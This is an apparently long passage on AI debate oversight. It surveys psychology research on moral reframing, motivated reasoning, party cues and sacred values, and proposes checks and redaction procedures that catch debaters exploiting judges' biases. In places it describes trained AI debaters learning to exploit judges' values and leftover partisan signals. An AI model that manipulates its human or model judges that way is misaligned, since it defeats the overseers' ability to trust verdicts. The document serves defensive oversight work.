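People rarely reframe arguments without help. In the 2015 paper, Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write arguments for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered a chance at a $50 bonus for succeeding. Only 9% appealed to a binding foundation, while 34% contradicted one. When 84 conservatives wrote arguments for official English aimed at liberals, 8% appealed to care or fairness. But when the researchers showed other participants both kinds of argument, 64% of liberals and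 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive. Some of them still said they wouldn't use it, perhaps because they didn't share the values it appealed to. A debater trained only to win has no reason to avoid the reframed argument.

Researchers had automated this kind of writing before chatbots became common. *The Moral Debater* (2022) describes a system that generates arguments in chosen moral terms. Liberals and conservatives ranked three of its arguments: one binding, one individualising and one with no control over its moral content. Conservatives put one of the two morally framed arguments first 75% of the time, and liberals 63%. Random ranking would give 67%, so moral framing helped a little with conservatives and not at all with liberals. Liberals put the binding argument first only 23% of the time, which fits what Jansson and Strimling later found.

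Models can also be judges, and then their own moral leanings matter. Kirgis gave 116 of the vignettes to 21 models from six companies and compared their ratings with those of a representative American sample. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. Larger and more capable models were generally further from the human average. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on one human sample and a small set of questions. Developers have since replaced the models he tested. But if a current judge model has the same leaning, training debaters to persuade it would reward arguments from care and fairness, even where the people it stands in for would give loyalty or authority more weight.

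A model judge may also be easier to persuade on morally ambiguous questions, where fitting arguments to its moral foundations matters. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, had one model try to talk another out of its decision in 100 morally ambiguous scenarios. The two most susceptible models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed their decisions in almost half of them. In a repeat of the test on clear-cut scenarios, with one strong persuader and one weak judge, persuasion had almost no effect. Models also differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. This suggests that choosing the judge model for a debate deserves at least as much care as choosing the debaters.

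### Is it wrong to argue from the judge's values?

Reframing can help a judge by showing her something she would otherwise miss. Robb Willer told Stanford News (2015) that morality divides people politically but "can also be a bridge" when speakers connect their position to the audience's values. In the military spending experiment, for example, liberals who read the fairness argument became more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and this change accounted for part of their increased support. A judge can check that belief against the evidence because it is about what the military does. She has learned something relevant from the argument if the belief is true, and the opposing debater can show her if it isn't.

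Reframing can also correct an imbalance in the arguments and so help the judge understand the question better. If debaters argue from care and fairness by default, a judge who cares about authority may reject a policy simply because nobody has explained how it relates to authority. Likewise, a judge who cares about fairness might reject making English the official language if she has heard about national unity but not about the policy's effect on immigrants' job prospects, which matters to her.

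The objection to reframing is that it can persuade people of a position for reasons that don't really support it. One of the arguments for universal healthcare in the 2015 paper was that uninsured people spread disease. Suppose a conservative reader accepts this and comes to support the policy. Most of what universal healthcare pays for has nothing to do with infection, and a much smaller programme of vaccination and treatment would meet her concern. She may also reject the idea that people have a right to healthcare, which is how many supporters defend the policy. The military spending argument aimed at liberals has the same weakness. A liberal who wants to help disadvantaged young people could support scholarships instead, and may reject the idea of military superiority that motivates many supporters of a large defence budget.

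Critics can also point to how reframed arguments persuade. Feinberg and Willer suggest that moral arguments may escape close scrutiny because they produce gut reactions, and in their environmental experiment disgust accounted for part of the effect. They also suggest that conservatives may have assumed the writer of the purity text was a fellow conservative, in which case the text would have persuaded them partly by signaling group membership.

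An assessor should ask whether the reason the judge accepted supports the policy being debated over the alternatives. If it does, the judge has a good reason for her verdict, even if most of the policy's supporters have a different one. If it only supports some narrower policy, the debater has used her values to get her to agree to something they don't justify. Reframing is not a fault in itself, but it makes this fault easier to commit and harder to notice.

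### Restating the argument to see if its support survives

An assessor can test a suspicious argument by changing its moral terms while keeping its facts. Suppose Alice, who wants beds to go to whoever needs them most, tells a judge who values loyalty that the newcomers include veterans who served their country. Or Bob, who wants to keep the beds for residents, tells a judge who values care that the residents on the waiting list include mothers with newborn babies. Either statement could win the debate, and both are accurate, although each applies to only three people in a group of forty.

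The check has five steps:

1. Find the argument that seems to have decided the debate and identify the foundation it appeals to. A language model can help with this. Jansson and Strimling asked GPT-4 to label their arguments, and it labelled all of them as they had intended. Counting moral words is less reliable, because the same word can be moral in one context and merely descriptive in another.
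2. Write a plain version that gives the same reason without the loaded language, and include any numbers the debater left out. For Alice's argument this would be "three of the forty newcomers are veterans".
3. Write a version in another foundation's terms, without adding or removing facts. Alice's could become a fairness argument, that three of the forty have earned help through their service.
4. Show each version to different judges with similar questionnaire scores, and show a further group no argument. The last group is necessary because opinions drift anyway, as they did by more than three points in Jansson and Strimling's control group. Restate the opponent's main argument in the same way, since plain wording probably makes any argument less persuasive.
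5. Ask the judges whether a narrower policy would satisfy the reason they found convincing. Reserving three beds for veterans would meet Alice's point without adopting her rule, and reserving three for mothers with newborns would meet Bob's.

The first two columns below show whether support for the debater's position survives each restatement:

| Plain version | Other foundation | What it suggests |
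|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | The facts support the argument in any terms |
| Survives | Falls | The reason depends on one foundation, so ask whether the judge accepts it on reflection |
| Falls | Survives | Moral language in general is persuading the judge, and the facts add little |
| Falls | Falls | The original wording did most of the work, so give the win less weight |

The second row calls for caution because some good reasons belong to only one foundation. If a city wants to build on a war cemetery, the strongest objection may be that the city owes something to the dead. Restated in terms of the care foundation, the objection is about the feelings of surviving relatives, which is a different and perhaps weaker reason. A judge who values loyalty or sanctity can reasonably find the original persuasive but not the restatement. So if a judge withdraws support when an argument is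 restated in terms of another foundation, that is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that the debater exploited the judge.

This check takes many judges. In Jansson and Strimling's experiment, binding arguments moved conservatives 8 points compared with no argument, but people's changes of opinion on a single issue had a standard deviation of about 48 points. Detecting a difference that small on one question takes about 560 judges for each version, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Averaging over nine questions lowered the standard deviation to about 18, which reduces the number to about 80 judges for each version. The full check therefore makes most sense for a batch of debates in which a developer suspects a recurring appeal. For a single advisory debate, the assessor can read the judge the plain version and ask her the question in step 5.

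Someone also has to write fair restatements, and few people do this well for values they don't share. It is practical to have a language model draft them, then ask one person who holds the value and one who doesn't to confirm that the facts and the reason are unchanged.

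## Detecting judgments that protect a group identity

Restating an argument in plain words helps only if the judge reads the plain facts fairly. On some contested subjects, people tend to interpret evidence in ways that agree with their group, which psychologists call identity-protective cognition. A debater can benefit from this without appealing to any moral concern, by making one answer feel like the one the judge's own side holds. Assessors need to detect when this has happened, which is hard because a judge who simply started with different beliefs can behave in much the same way.

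### Why bending the evidence can pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain the tendency by what a person stands to lose. One citizen's opinion about nuclear waste has almost no effect on what happens to the waste, so she loses little by being wrong. But if her opinion differs from the one her friends expect, she may lose their trust, her standing in the community or even work.

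Suppose the right policy is worth *B* to someone, her opinion has a probability *p* of deciding the policy, and disagreeing with her group would mean a social loss of *S*. She is better off siding with the group whenever *S* > *pB*. If *B* is £10,000 and *p* is one in a million, being right is worth a penny to her, and one awkward family dinner is a greater loss than that. Nobody does this sum consciously. Kahan and colleagues describe the process as psychological self-defence, and argue that it can be rational for each person even though it is disastrous for a society that needs to agree on the facts.

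They also stress that it is rare. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, because neither answer signals membership in a group. When positions on a fact don't signal membership, people at every level of scientific understanding generally form views that fit the evidence.

A debate judge's verdict settles the debate, so *p* is higher for her than for a citizen with an opinion. In training, though, her verdict is one of thousands, and *p* is small again. If she gives her verdict privately, her friends never hear of it, which lowers *S*. Privacy may not remove *S* altogether, because Kahan and colleagues think people have a psychological stake in their groups as well as a material one. A debater can raise *S* during the debate by suggesting what sort of person would accept the other side's evidence.

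### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these invented figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
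| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The correct method is to compare rates. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the figures support gun control. Most people take a shortcut and compare raw counts instead. They notice that 223 is much larger than 75, the number of cities with gun control where crime did not rise, or that it is larger than 107. Either comparison suggests that gun control makes crime worse.

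Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Each participant saw one of four versions, two about a trial of a cream for skin rashes and two about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers used the same numbers throughout but swapped the column headings within each pair, so that the cream or the ban worked in one version and made things worse in the other. They also measured numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully.

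Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin-cream table, whatever their politics. Among people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% of those who saw the skin-cream table read it correctly, compared with 57% of those who saw the gun table. Liberal Democrats did better on the gun table when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that the ban increased crime.

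Surprisingly, this partisan gap was larger among more numerate people. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it hurt their side. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so it is only a rough estimate.

Kahan and colleagues think numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting the shortcut's answer when they liked it and working through the rates to the correct answer when they didn't. When the correct answer suited their side, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate conservatives by 21 points, and the gap among liberals was 32 points. When it hurt their side, the gaps were 3 and 11 points, neither reliably different from zero. Participants weren't just choosing their side's answer without looking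 at the table, because then the less numerate would have done as well as the highly numerate.

If this account is right, someone who recruits more numerate judges for political debates could end up with more partisan verdicts.

### Are numerate people more partisan?

Later studies have generally found the partisan gap again, but most have not found that it grows with numeracy. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the test with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They found no evidence that numerate people were more biased, according to *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans figures about immigration policy. They say they reproduced the effect, but they found no extra polarisation among the most numerate.

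Some of the failures to replicate are open to dispute. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman found motivated reasoning but did not find that numeracy affected it. Guest authors on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. In one experiment in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, numeracy did not significantly change how far people leaned towards their existing attitudes, but the researchers considered that result inconclusive.

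*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports the most persuasive test, which used five contentious issues and a large sample chosen to represent the American population. Participants read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, but numerate participants were more accurate than less numerate ones whether or not it suited them.

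It still makes sense to choose judges who are good with numbers, because they will probably read both sides' evidence better. But we have no good reason to expect them to be free of partisan bias.

### Loyalty or prior belief?

The partisan gap may also come from people's prior beliefs rather than loyalty to a group. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that many experiments on politically motivated reasoning can't distinguish the two. Experimenters can randomly assign the table people see but not their politics, and liberals and conservatives have usually spent years hearing different things about guns.

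Suppose one judge thinks there is an 80% chance that handgun bans reduce crime, and another thinks the chance is 20%. Both read a study whose result is three times as likely if bans work as if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, each should multiply their odds by three. The first judge goes from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92%, and the second from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. Both have treated the evidence identically and correctly, but they still disagree about whether bans work. Their disagreement is therefore not a sign that either is protecting a group identity. This is also a problem for debate experiments that recruit judges with opposed beliefs.

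Kahan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking what the table showed and not whether bans work. But prior beliefs can affect that answer too, if people know they sometimes misread tables. Suppose each judge reads such tables correctly 70% of the time, and assumes before looking that this one probably agrees with what she already believes. At a glance, the table seems to say that crime rose. For the first judge, the chance that it really shows a fall is

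(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

She concludes that she has probably misread it and either checks again or answers "fell". The same calculation gives the second judge 0.10, so he trusts his first reading. Kahan and colleagues attribute this pattern to identity, but neither judge in the example cares what other people think of them.

One of Kahan and colleagues' own results suggests that expectations affect how people read data. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, a nonpartisan expectation had an effect about as large as the partisan gap among less numerate people.

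Even after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs, participants were more accurate when the result suited their politics. This suggests that something besides prior belief affects their judgments, but it isn't conclusive, because survey questions measure beliefs imprecisely and the effects of unmeasured beliefs can be mistaken for group loyalty. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* goes further and examines whether the mechanism Kahan describes involves motivated reasoning at all.

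Judgments that protect a group identity are also harder to detect when the question involves values. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, discuss an earlier experiment on whether the death penalty is constitutional. They point out that participants may already have known other research on deterrence, and that the legal question depends partly on values, which a judge may properly consider. A conservative and a progressive who reach different verdicts on shelter beds may likewise just be applying their values. An experimenter therefore needs to vary something that should not affect the answer, like the names on the résumés in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study.

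### How professional judges compare

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues did this with two invented legal cases. In one, the defendants had left 400 large refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the containers were for people crossing the border illegally, and half that they were for construction workers building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that the law forbade it. Depending on the version, the centre supported abortion rights or opposed abortion. The researchers considered these differences legally irrelevant, as did a group of lawyers and one judge.

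They measured each participant's cultural outlook with questions about equality and the role of government. They then estimated how much more likely people with a given outlook were to find a violation when that verdict suited their side. The figures average the two cases:

| Group | Number of people | Effect of identity (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | ±6 |
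| Law students | 284 | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | ±12 |

In the water case, 77% of members of the public with a hierarchical and individualist outlook found a violation when the containers were for migrants, but 41% did when they were for the fence builders. Among people with an egalitarian and communitarian outlook, 52% found a violation when the containers were for migrants and 74% did when they were for the fence builders. Judges with these outlooks showed no such pattern. The judges' result was 20 times more consistent with no effect than with a 10-point effect, but less than three times more consistent with no effect than with a 5-point effect, so they may still have a small bias.

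The same judges were as divided as the public on the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people only when they are doing legal work. They think experience teaches lawyers to notice the features of a case that matter and ignore the rest. The experiment compared people who already had legal training with people who didn't, so some of the difference could come from who enters the profession.

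The experiment involved no AI debates, so applying its results to them is an inference. Hiring retired judges to decide debates about shelter policy probably won't help unless the question is legal. General lessons in critical thinking look unpromising for the same reason. A better plan would be to give debate judges many practice debates of the kind they will decide, and to tell them afterwards when an irrelevant detail changed their verdicts. This may take a long time. Every law student in the experiment had completed at least one semester, yet the evidence suggested that they were still about half as biased as the public.

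It may also work less well for value questions than for law. Lawyers share conventions about which considerations count, but a judge deciding who should get a shelter bed has to decide some of that herself. Whoever runs the debates could partly make up for this by stating in advance which facts are relevant. For example, they could say that the number of people on the waiting list matters but the political views of the charity that runs the shelter don't.

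### Spotting a membership test

Suppose Bob, who wants shelter beds reserved for residents, claims that residents wait longer in cities that admit newcomers, and Alice disputes this. Few people are loyal to either answer, so a judge would normally look at the evidence. But Bob could tell a conservative judge that only activists who look down on people like the judge quote the study that found no difference. Alice could tell a progressive judge that the study that found longer waits is popular with people who despise migrants. Either remark turns a question about waiting times into one about whose side the judge is on. A party label would do this faster, but describing the kind of person who believes the claim is enough.

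The remark itself is usually easy to find in a transcript. It is harder to tell whether it affected the judge, because each of the likely signs also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What the assessor can try |
|---|---|---|
| The judge questions every detail of one side's evidence and accepts the other's at a glance | Surprising claims deserve more checking | Show another judge with similar views the same study with the result reversed |
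| She rejects a method in one study and accepts it in another | The studies differ in quality | Ask her to rate the methods before she sees the results |
| Her reasons mention who believes a claim more than what supports it | Some sources really are unreliable | Ask for her reasons again without any mention of people or groups |
| She misreads figures in the direction that suits her side | The figures are hard to read | Give her the same numbers under a neutral heading |

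The last check is a small version of the skin-cream experiment. If the judge correctly interprets a table about rashes but misinterprets the same numbers in a table about migrants, the cause could be her prior beliefs or her group loyalty, but not her arithmetic. To test for loyalty, the assessor should keep the evidence the same and change an irrelevant detail, such as whether a church or a migrants' rights group runs the shelter. If her verdict changes with that detail, her prior beliefs about waiting times can't easily explain the change.

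This test needs a group of judges. To detect a 22-point effect, the size found in the public, the assessor needs about 80 judges of similar outlook for each version, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Judges with milder views would probably show a smaller effect, because the 22-point figure comes from people well away from the average outlook. The assessor should also run the test on judges from both left and right. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found little evidence that liberals and conservatives differ in how prone they are to politically motivated reasoning, and Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined that study.

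### Remedies

One remedy is to pay people for correct answers. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. This suggests that some people give partisan answers to cheer for their side, even when they know the answer is wrong or know that they don't know. Someone running a debate should announce the payment before it starts, because a payment announced after people have read the evidence can stop them from cheering but can't change how they read it.

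Paying judges for accuracy works only on questions that have a correct answer. In the shelter debate, the organiser could pay judges for correctly reporting what each waiting-time study found, but not for deciding who should get the beds. This would still be useful, because a verdict based on misread evidence is unreliable whatever the judge's values.

Another remedy, self-affirmation, aims to make disagreeing with the group less threatening. People typically write for a few minutes about something they value that is unrelated to the dispute, such as their family or music. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that people who had done this were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment. But in 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published together the results of tests by several research teams, which consistently found that self-affirmation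 had little effect on political attitudes and beliefs. The exercise is quick and probably harmless, but having done it is not a good reason to trust a judge's verdict more.

Kahan and colleagues expect little from teaching people to reason better, and argue instead for keeping facts from becoming symbols of group membership. An organiser has more control over this in a debate than a government has over public argument. She can have judges settle the factual questions before they hear which side each answer helps, and remove remarks about the kind of person who believes a claim. She can also require debaters to give rates, such as "75% against 84%", instead of raw counts, so that judges have no calculation to do more carefully for one side than for the other.

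## Finding and removing party cues and in-group signals

A party cue is a signal of which party or group favours a position, such as a remark about the kind of person who believes a claim. If Bob mentions that conservative councillors want to keep shelter beds for residents, a conservative judge can side with him, and a progressive judge against him, without weighing anything else in the debate. An organiser can easily delete the word "conservative", but other parts of the transcript often reveal the same affiliation, and removing every hint can also remove information the judge needs.

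### When following a party makes sense

Relying on a cue can be reasonable. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes people who face complex questions with little time as "cognitive misers", who collect only as much information as they think a decision needs. If a party shares the judge's values and has studied the policy, it may be a better guide than her own hurried reading.

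Suppose her party takes the position she would endorse on reflection 75% of the time, and she would find that position herself 60% of the time after skimming the transcript. If she only has time to skim, she does better to follow the party. If a careful reading raises her own accuracy to 85%, she should trust her reading, although the cue still counts for something. Say she starts undecided, the party says yes and her careful reading says no. If her errors are independent of the party's, the odds of yes are

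(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.53

or a 35% chance. The cue lowers her confidence in "no" from 85% to 65% but doesn't change her verdict.

A cue is much weaker evidence when a debater gets to choose it. Suppose ten councillors from the judge's party decide independently, and each backs the right position 75% of the time. The view of one councillor picked at random is useful evidence, because he is three times as likely to back a position if it is right than if it is wrong. But if a debater can search all ten for one who agrees with him, he will almost certainly find one if he is right, and will find one 94% of the time if he is wrong. That councillor's endorsement is then almost useless as evidence. So a judge has reason to distrust cues in a debate even if she sensibly follows her party when she votes.

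### How far cues move people

The most striking results come from four experiments that Geoffrey Cohen reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003). In the first, students with firm political views read a news report about an invented welfare policy. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added housing, food and medical benefits. The stringent version paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with little else. The report stated that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives and 10% of Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse, and quoted a politician from each party. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7:

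| | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous policy, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent policy, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous policy, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent policy, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Support from their own party raised liberals' ratings by 2.3 points and conservatives' by 2.8. These effects are large, but each figure in the table is based on only about nine people. When other students read the policies without party information, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the stringent one, so the difference between the policies was clear enough.

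The politicians' quotations, not only the parties' positions, could have persuaded students. Cohen therefore ran a smaller experiment with 29 liberals in which the report gave only the percentages. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous policy lowered support by 1.1 points, from 5.20 to 4.07, compared with about 1.6 points in a similar experiment that included the quotations.

The students still read the policy when they knew the parties' positions. In the last experiment, liberals who learned that Democrats opposed a job-training programme remembered as many details as those who didn't, but they described the programme as less generous. Among students who didn't know the parties' positions, 76% wrote an editorial in favour of it, while 71% of those who knew Democrats opposed it wrote one against it. Students also denied that their party had influenced them, though they expected it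 to influence other people. So an assessor can't rule out a cue's effect by asking the judge whether it mattered.

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) tested whether Donald Trump's supporters would follow him in either a liberal or a conservative direction, using real policy statements he had made on both sides. The people most likely to follow him were those with little political knowledge, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives. This doesn't show that Republicans are easier to lead than Democrats, because the design depended on one unusual leader. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* notes that Barber and Pope also found that Barack Obama's positions affected Democrats, though the evidence for Trump was stronger.

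### Do arguments still work against a cue?

People swayed by a party cue could still be open to argument. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) reports two experiments in which information about a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as cues from party leaders did. He adds that people rarely have even a little of this information.

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested the question on a larger scale, with more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden (MIT Sloan, *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought*, 2023). Each person rated their opinions on about 5 of 24 issues on a seven-point scale (Rand and Tappin, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*). Before answering, people saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither.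 For example, some Trump voters read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported it.

We can write a person's support for the leader's position as

A = a + bC + dM + eCM

where *C* is 1 if the person saw the leader's position and *M* is 1 if they saw the opposing message, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the leader's position raises support by 0.5 (*b*) and the message lowers it by 0.4 (*d*). If people weigh the two separately, *e* is zero and seeing both raises support by 0.1. If loyalty makes them ignore the message, *e* is +0.4 and support rises by the full 0.5. Tappin and colleagues found that leaders' positions did move people, but found no evidence that they meaningfully weakened the messages, which corresponds to an *e* near zero. Brailey and Kelly later reproduced the results and found that they held up under further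 checks.

These findings partly fit with Cohen's, because he mainly measured how far a party cue moves people, while Tappin and colleagues measured whether the cue stops an argument from moving them. Some disagreement remains, because the policy's actual benefits had little influence on Cohen's students once they knew where the parties stood.

The kind of cue probably explains part of the difference between Cohen's results and those of Tappin and colleagues. Cohen described two parties as almost completely opposed and, in most of his experiments, added their slogans. Tappin and colleagues gave the leader's position without the talking points that usually come with it, a limitation they acknowledge. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, 2013) found in experiments on drilling and immigration that party polarisation strengthened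 the effect of endorsements and weakened the effect of substantive information. People also became more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

The effect of party cues also depends on the issue. Researchers writing about their own experiment for the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2019 found weaker cue effects when a policy's ideological direction was obvious. Democrats followed their party whether it favored sales or income taxes, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites research in which cues had little effect on attitudes to abortion. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, a source from their own party raised Democrats' support for combining geoengineering with emissions cuts only from 62% to 65%, and Republicans' preferences barely changed.

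An AI debate gives judges more argument than most of these experiments did, which should limit a cue's effect. The risk is greatest for unfamiliar policies on which the parties sharply disagree. The shelter rule could easily be one of these, and a cue could decide a close debate about it.

### Signals that remain without party names

Slogans and talking points can work as cues in the same way as party labels, according to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*. A redactor should look for at least five kinds of signal:

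| Signal | Examples from right and left | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "illegals"; "undocumented neighbours" | "people without legal residence" |
| Named authorities | A conservative think tank; a progressive campaign group | What the source found and how |
| Choice of examples | A struggling shopkeeper; a struggling union organiser | The same hardship, with how common it is |
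| Dialect and style | The idiom of a talk-radio host; the idiom of a campus activist | The same plain prose for both debaters |
| Claims of shared membership | "Those of us who go to church"; "those of us who march" | Nothing |

Removing the last kind loses no real information when the debater is speaking of itself, because an AI system doesn't go to church or join marches. Named authorities are harder to deal with, because a name may serve as evidence of expertise or as an in-group signal, depending on the question. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) suggests this. It found that on some international issues even experts from the opposing side could change people's opinions, while on others only messages attributed to a party had an effect.

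People can also guess which political side a text comes from when it has no obvious label. Feinberg and Willer suspected that conservatives took the writer of their purity text for a fellow conservative. Cohen's students placed the job-training programme near the middle of a liberal-to-conservative scale without party information, but closer to the conservative end when they knew that Democrats opposed it. More educated people tend to recognise partisan cues better, so redaction may hide a text's side from some judges but not others.

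This evidence shows that people infer sides from text, but not how often they guess correctly. That rate will vary with the topic and the debaters, so an organiser needs to measure it on her own transcripts.

### A redaction procedure

1. Keep the original transcript, and decide what counts as a signal before anyone knows who won.
2. Remove the names of parties, politicians and partisan organisations, along with claims of membership. Where a role matters, keep the role, as in "the charity that runs the shelter".
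3. Paraphrase both debaters into the same neutral style. Leave their moral reasons in place. "A city owes its own residents first" is an argument from loyalty and should stay.
4. Test whether a classifier, meaning a model trained to sort texts, can still guess the side.
5. Check that every claim, figure, reason and qualification has survived.

A language model can do the paraphrasing, but its supposedly neutral wording may favor one side. In an exploratory analysis, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) found that AI-written messages were more persuasive to people who identified more strongly as Democrats. Human-written messages showed a similar pattern, and the cause could be the positions argued as well as the wording. It is safest to have one reader from each camp mark any phrase that sounds like the other camp's.

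Step 4 needs care because the position itself gives a clue. Most readers would guess that an argument for admitting newcomers comes from the left, however neutral its wording. The organiser can avoid this problem by testing the process on pairs of texts written to argue for the same position with the same facts, one sounding like a progressive and the other like a conservative. The classifier should identify the progressive text easily before redaction. Otherwise, its failure afterwards wouldn't show that the redaction worked. After redaction, it should be right about half the time.

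A test on 30 texts has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a result of 50% doesn't rule out a serious leak. About 200 texts are needed to distinguish a classifier that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Politically attentive people from both camps should try the same task, since they may notice signals that the classifier misses.

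For step 5, someone who doesn't know the verdict can list the points in the original and look for each one in the new version. The debaters can report omissions, but a person should decide on each complaint, because a debater also gains from restoring a useful signal. During training, debaters will learn to use whatever signals remain after redaction, so the organiser has to repeat the guessing test as training continues, preferably with a new classifier.

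### What redaction costs

Who supports a policy is sometimes evidence about it, as when a charity that houses newcomers supports giving residents priority, or a residents' association supports opening the beds to everyone. The students in Cohen's study responded to this kind of unexpected support. They rated the generous policy higher than the stringent one when Republicans were the backers, and tended to rate the stringent one higher when Democrats were. Cohen suggests that people may trust speakers who argue against their own expected biases.

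The organiser can keep much of this information by asking the judge for two verdicts. The judge first decides from the redacted transcript. She then sees a full list of who supports each position and may change her verdict, giving her reason. The organiser should compile the list, because a debater would include only the names that helped their side. A party name alone is a poor reason to change a verdict, and the organiser can test whether it has that effect by swapping the party labels.

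Redaction can also remove cues that would make a judge more willing to listen. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025), an experiment with British and American participants, people ended up less polarised when a counterargument came from someone in their own party than when it came from an opponent or a nonpartisan. The effect was statistically weak, and lower polarisation isn't the same as a better verdict, but the result suggests that people may sometimes listen more to a member of their own party than to a speaker with no visible allegiance.

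Paraphrasing testimony from someone who has slept rough into an official's prose may remove the detail that made it credible, and it treats the official's way of speaking as neutral. Some disputes have no neutral vocabulary. In a debate about abortion, "fetus" and "unborn child" each sound partisan to some people, so the organiser may have to let each side use its own term.

Where redaction is impractical, the organiser can add information about the policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) found in two large experiments that policy information weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking alone did not. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) found that Trump's endorsement in October 2020 raised support for Covid vaccines among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. By April 2021, endorsements from Obama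 and Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing to get vaccinated. Information about how well the vaccines worked increased willingness by similar amounts among strong Republicans and strong Democrats. A councillor who has to read an unredacted debate would therefore gain more from a page on what each shelter rule has done elsewhere than from an instruction to think carefully and ignore the parties.

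## Handling sacred values, taboo trade-offs and moral outrage

A judge may reject a policy at once because it puts a price on something she thinks should have none, even if she never learns which party supports it. Psychologists call a value sacred if its holder refuses to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. Common examples are human life, holy places and the right to vote. A debater can exploit a sacred value by making the opponent look willing to trade it away, even when both sides' policies involve the same trade.

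### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as so infinitely important that it forbids its members even to compare it with ordinary values. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, such as money and a house. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a vote and money. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as one child's life and another's.

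Comparisons can offend people even when nobody acts on them. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked what their children are worth in money find the question offensive as well as confusing. Tetlock and colleagues explain that some commitments partly consist of refusing to compare. A father who works out how much money he would accept for his daughter has already failed her in some way, even if he turns it down.

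Their first experiment recruited students from political groups ranging from libertarian to Marxist. Taboo trades such as buying votes, organs or adoption rights produced average outrage of 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.68 for routine purchases. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo trades, but libertarians hardly did. An organiser therefore can't assume that all judges hold the same things sacred.

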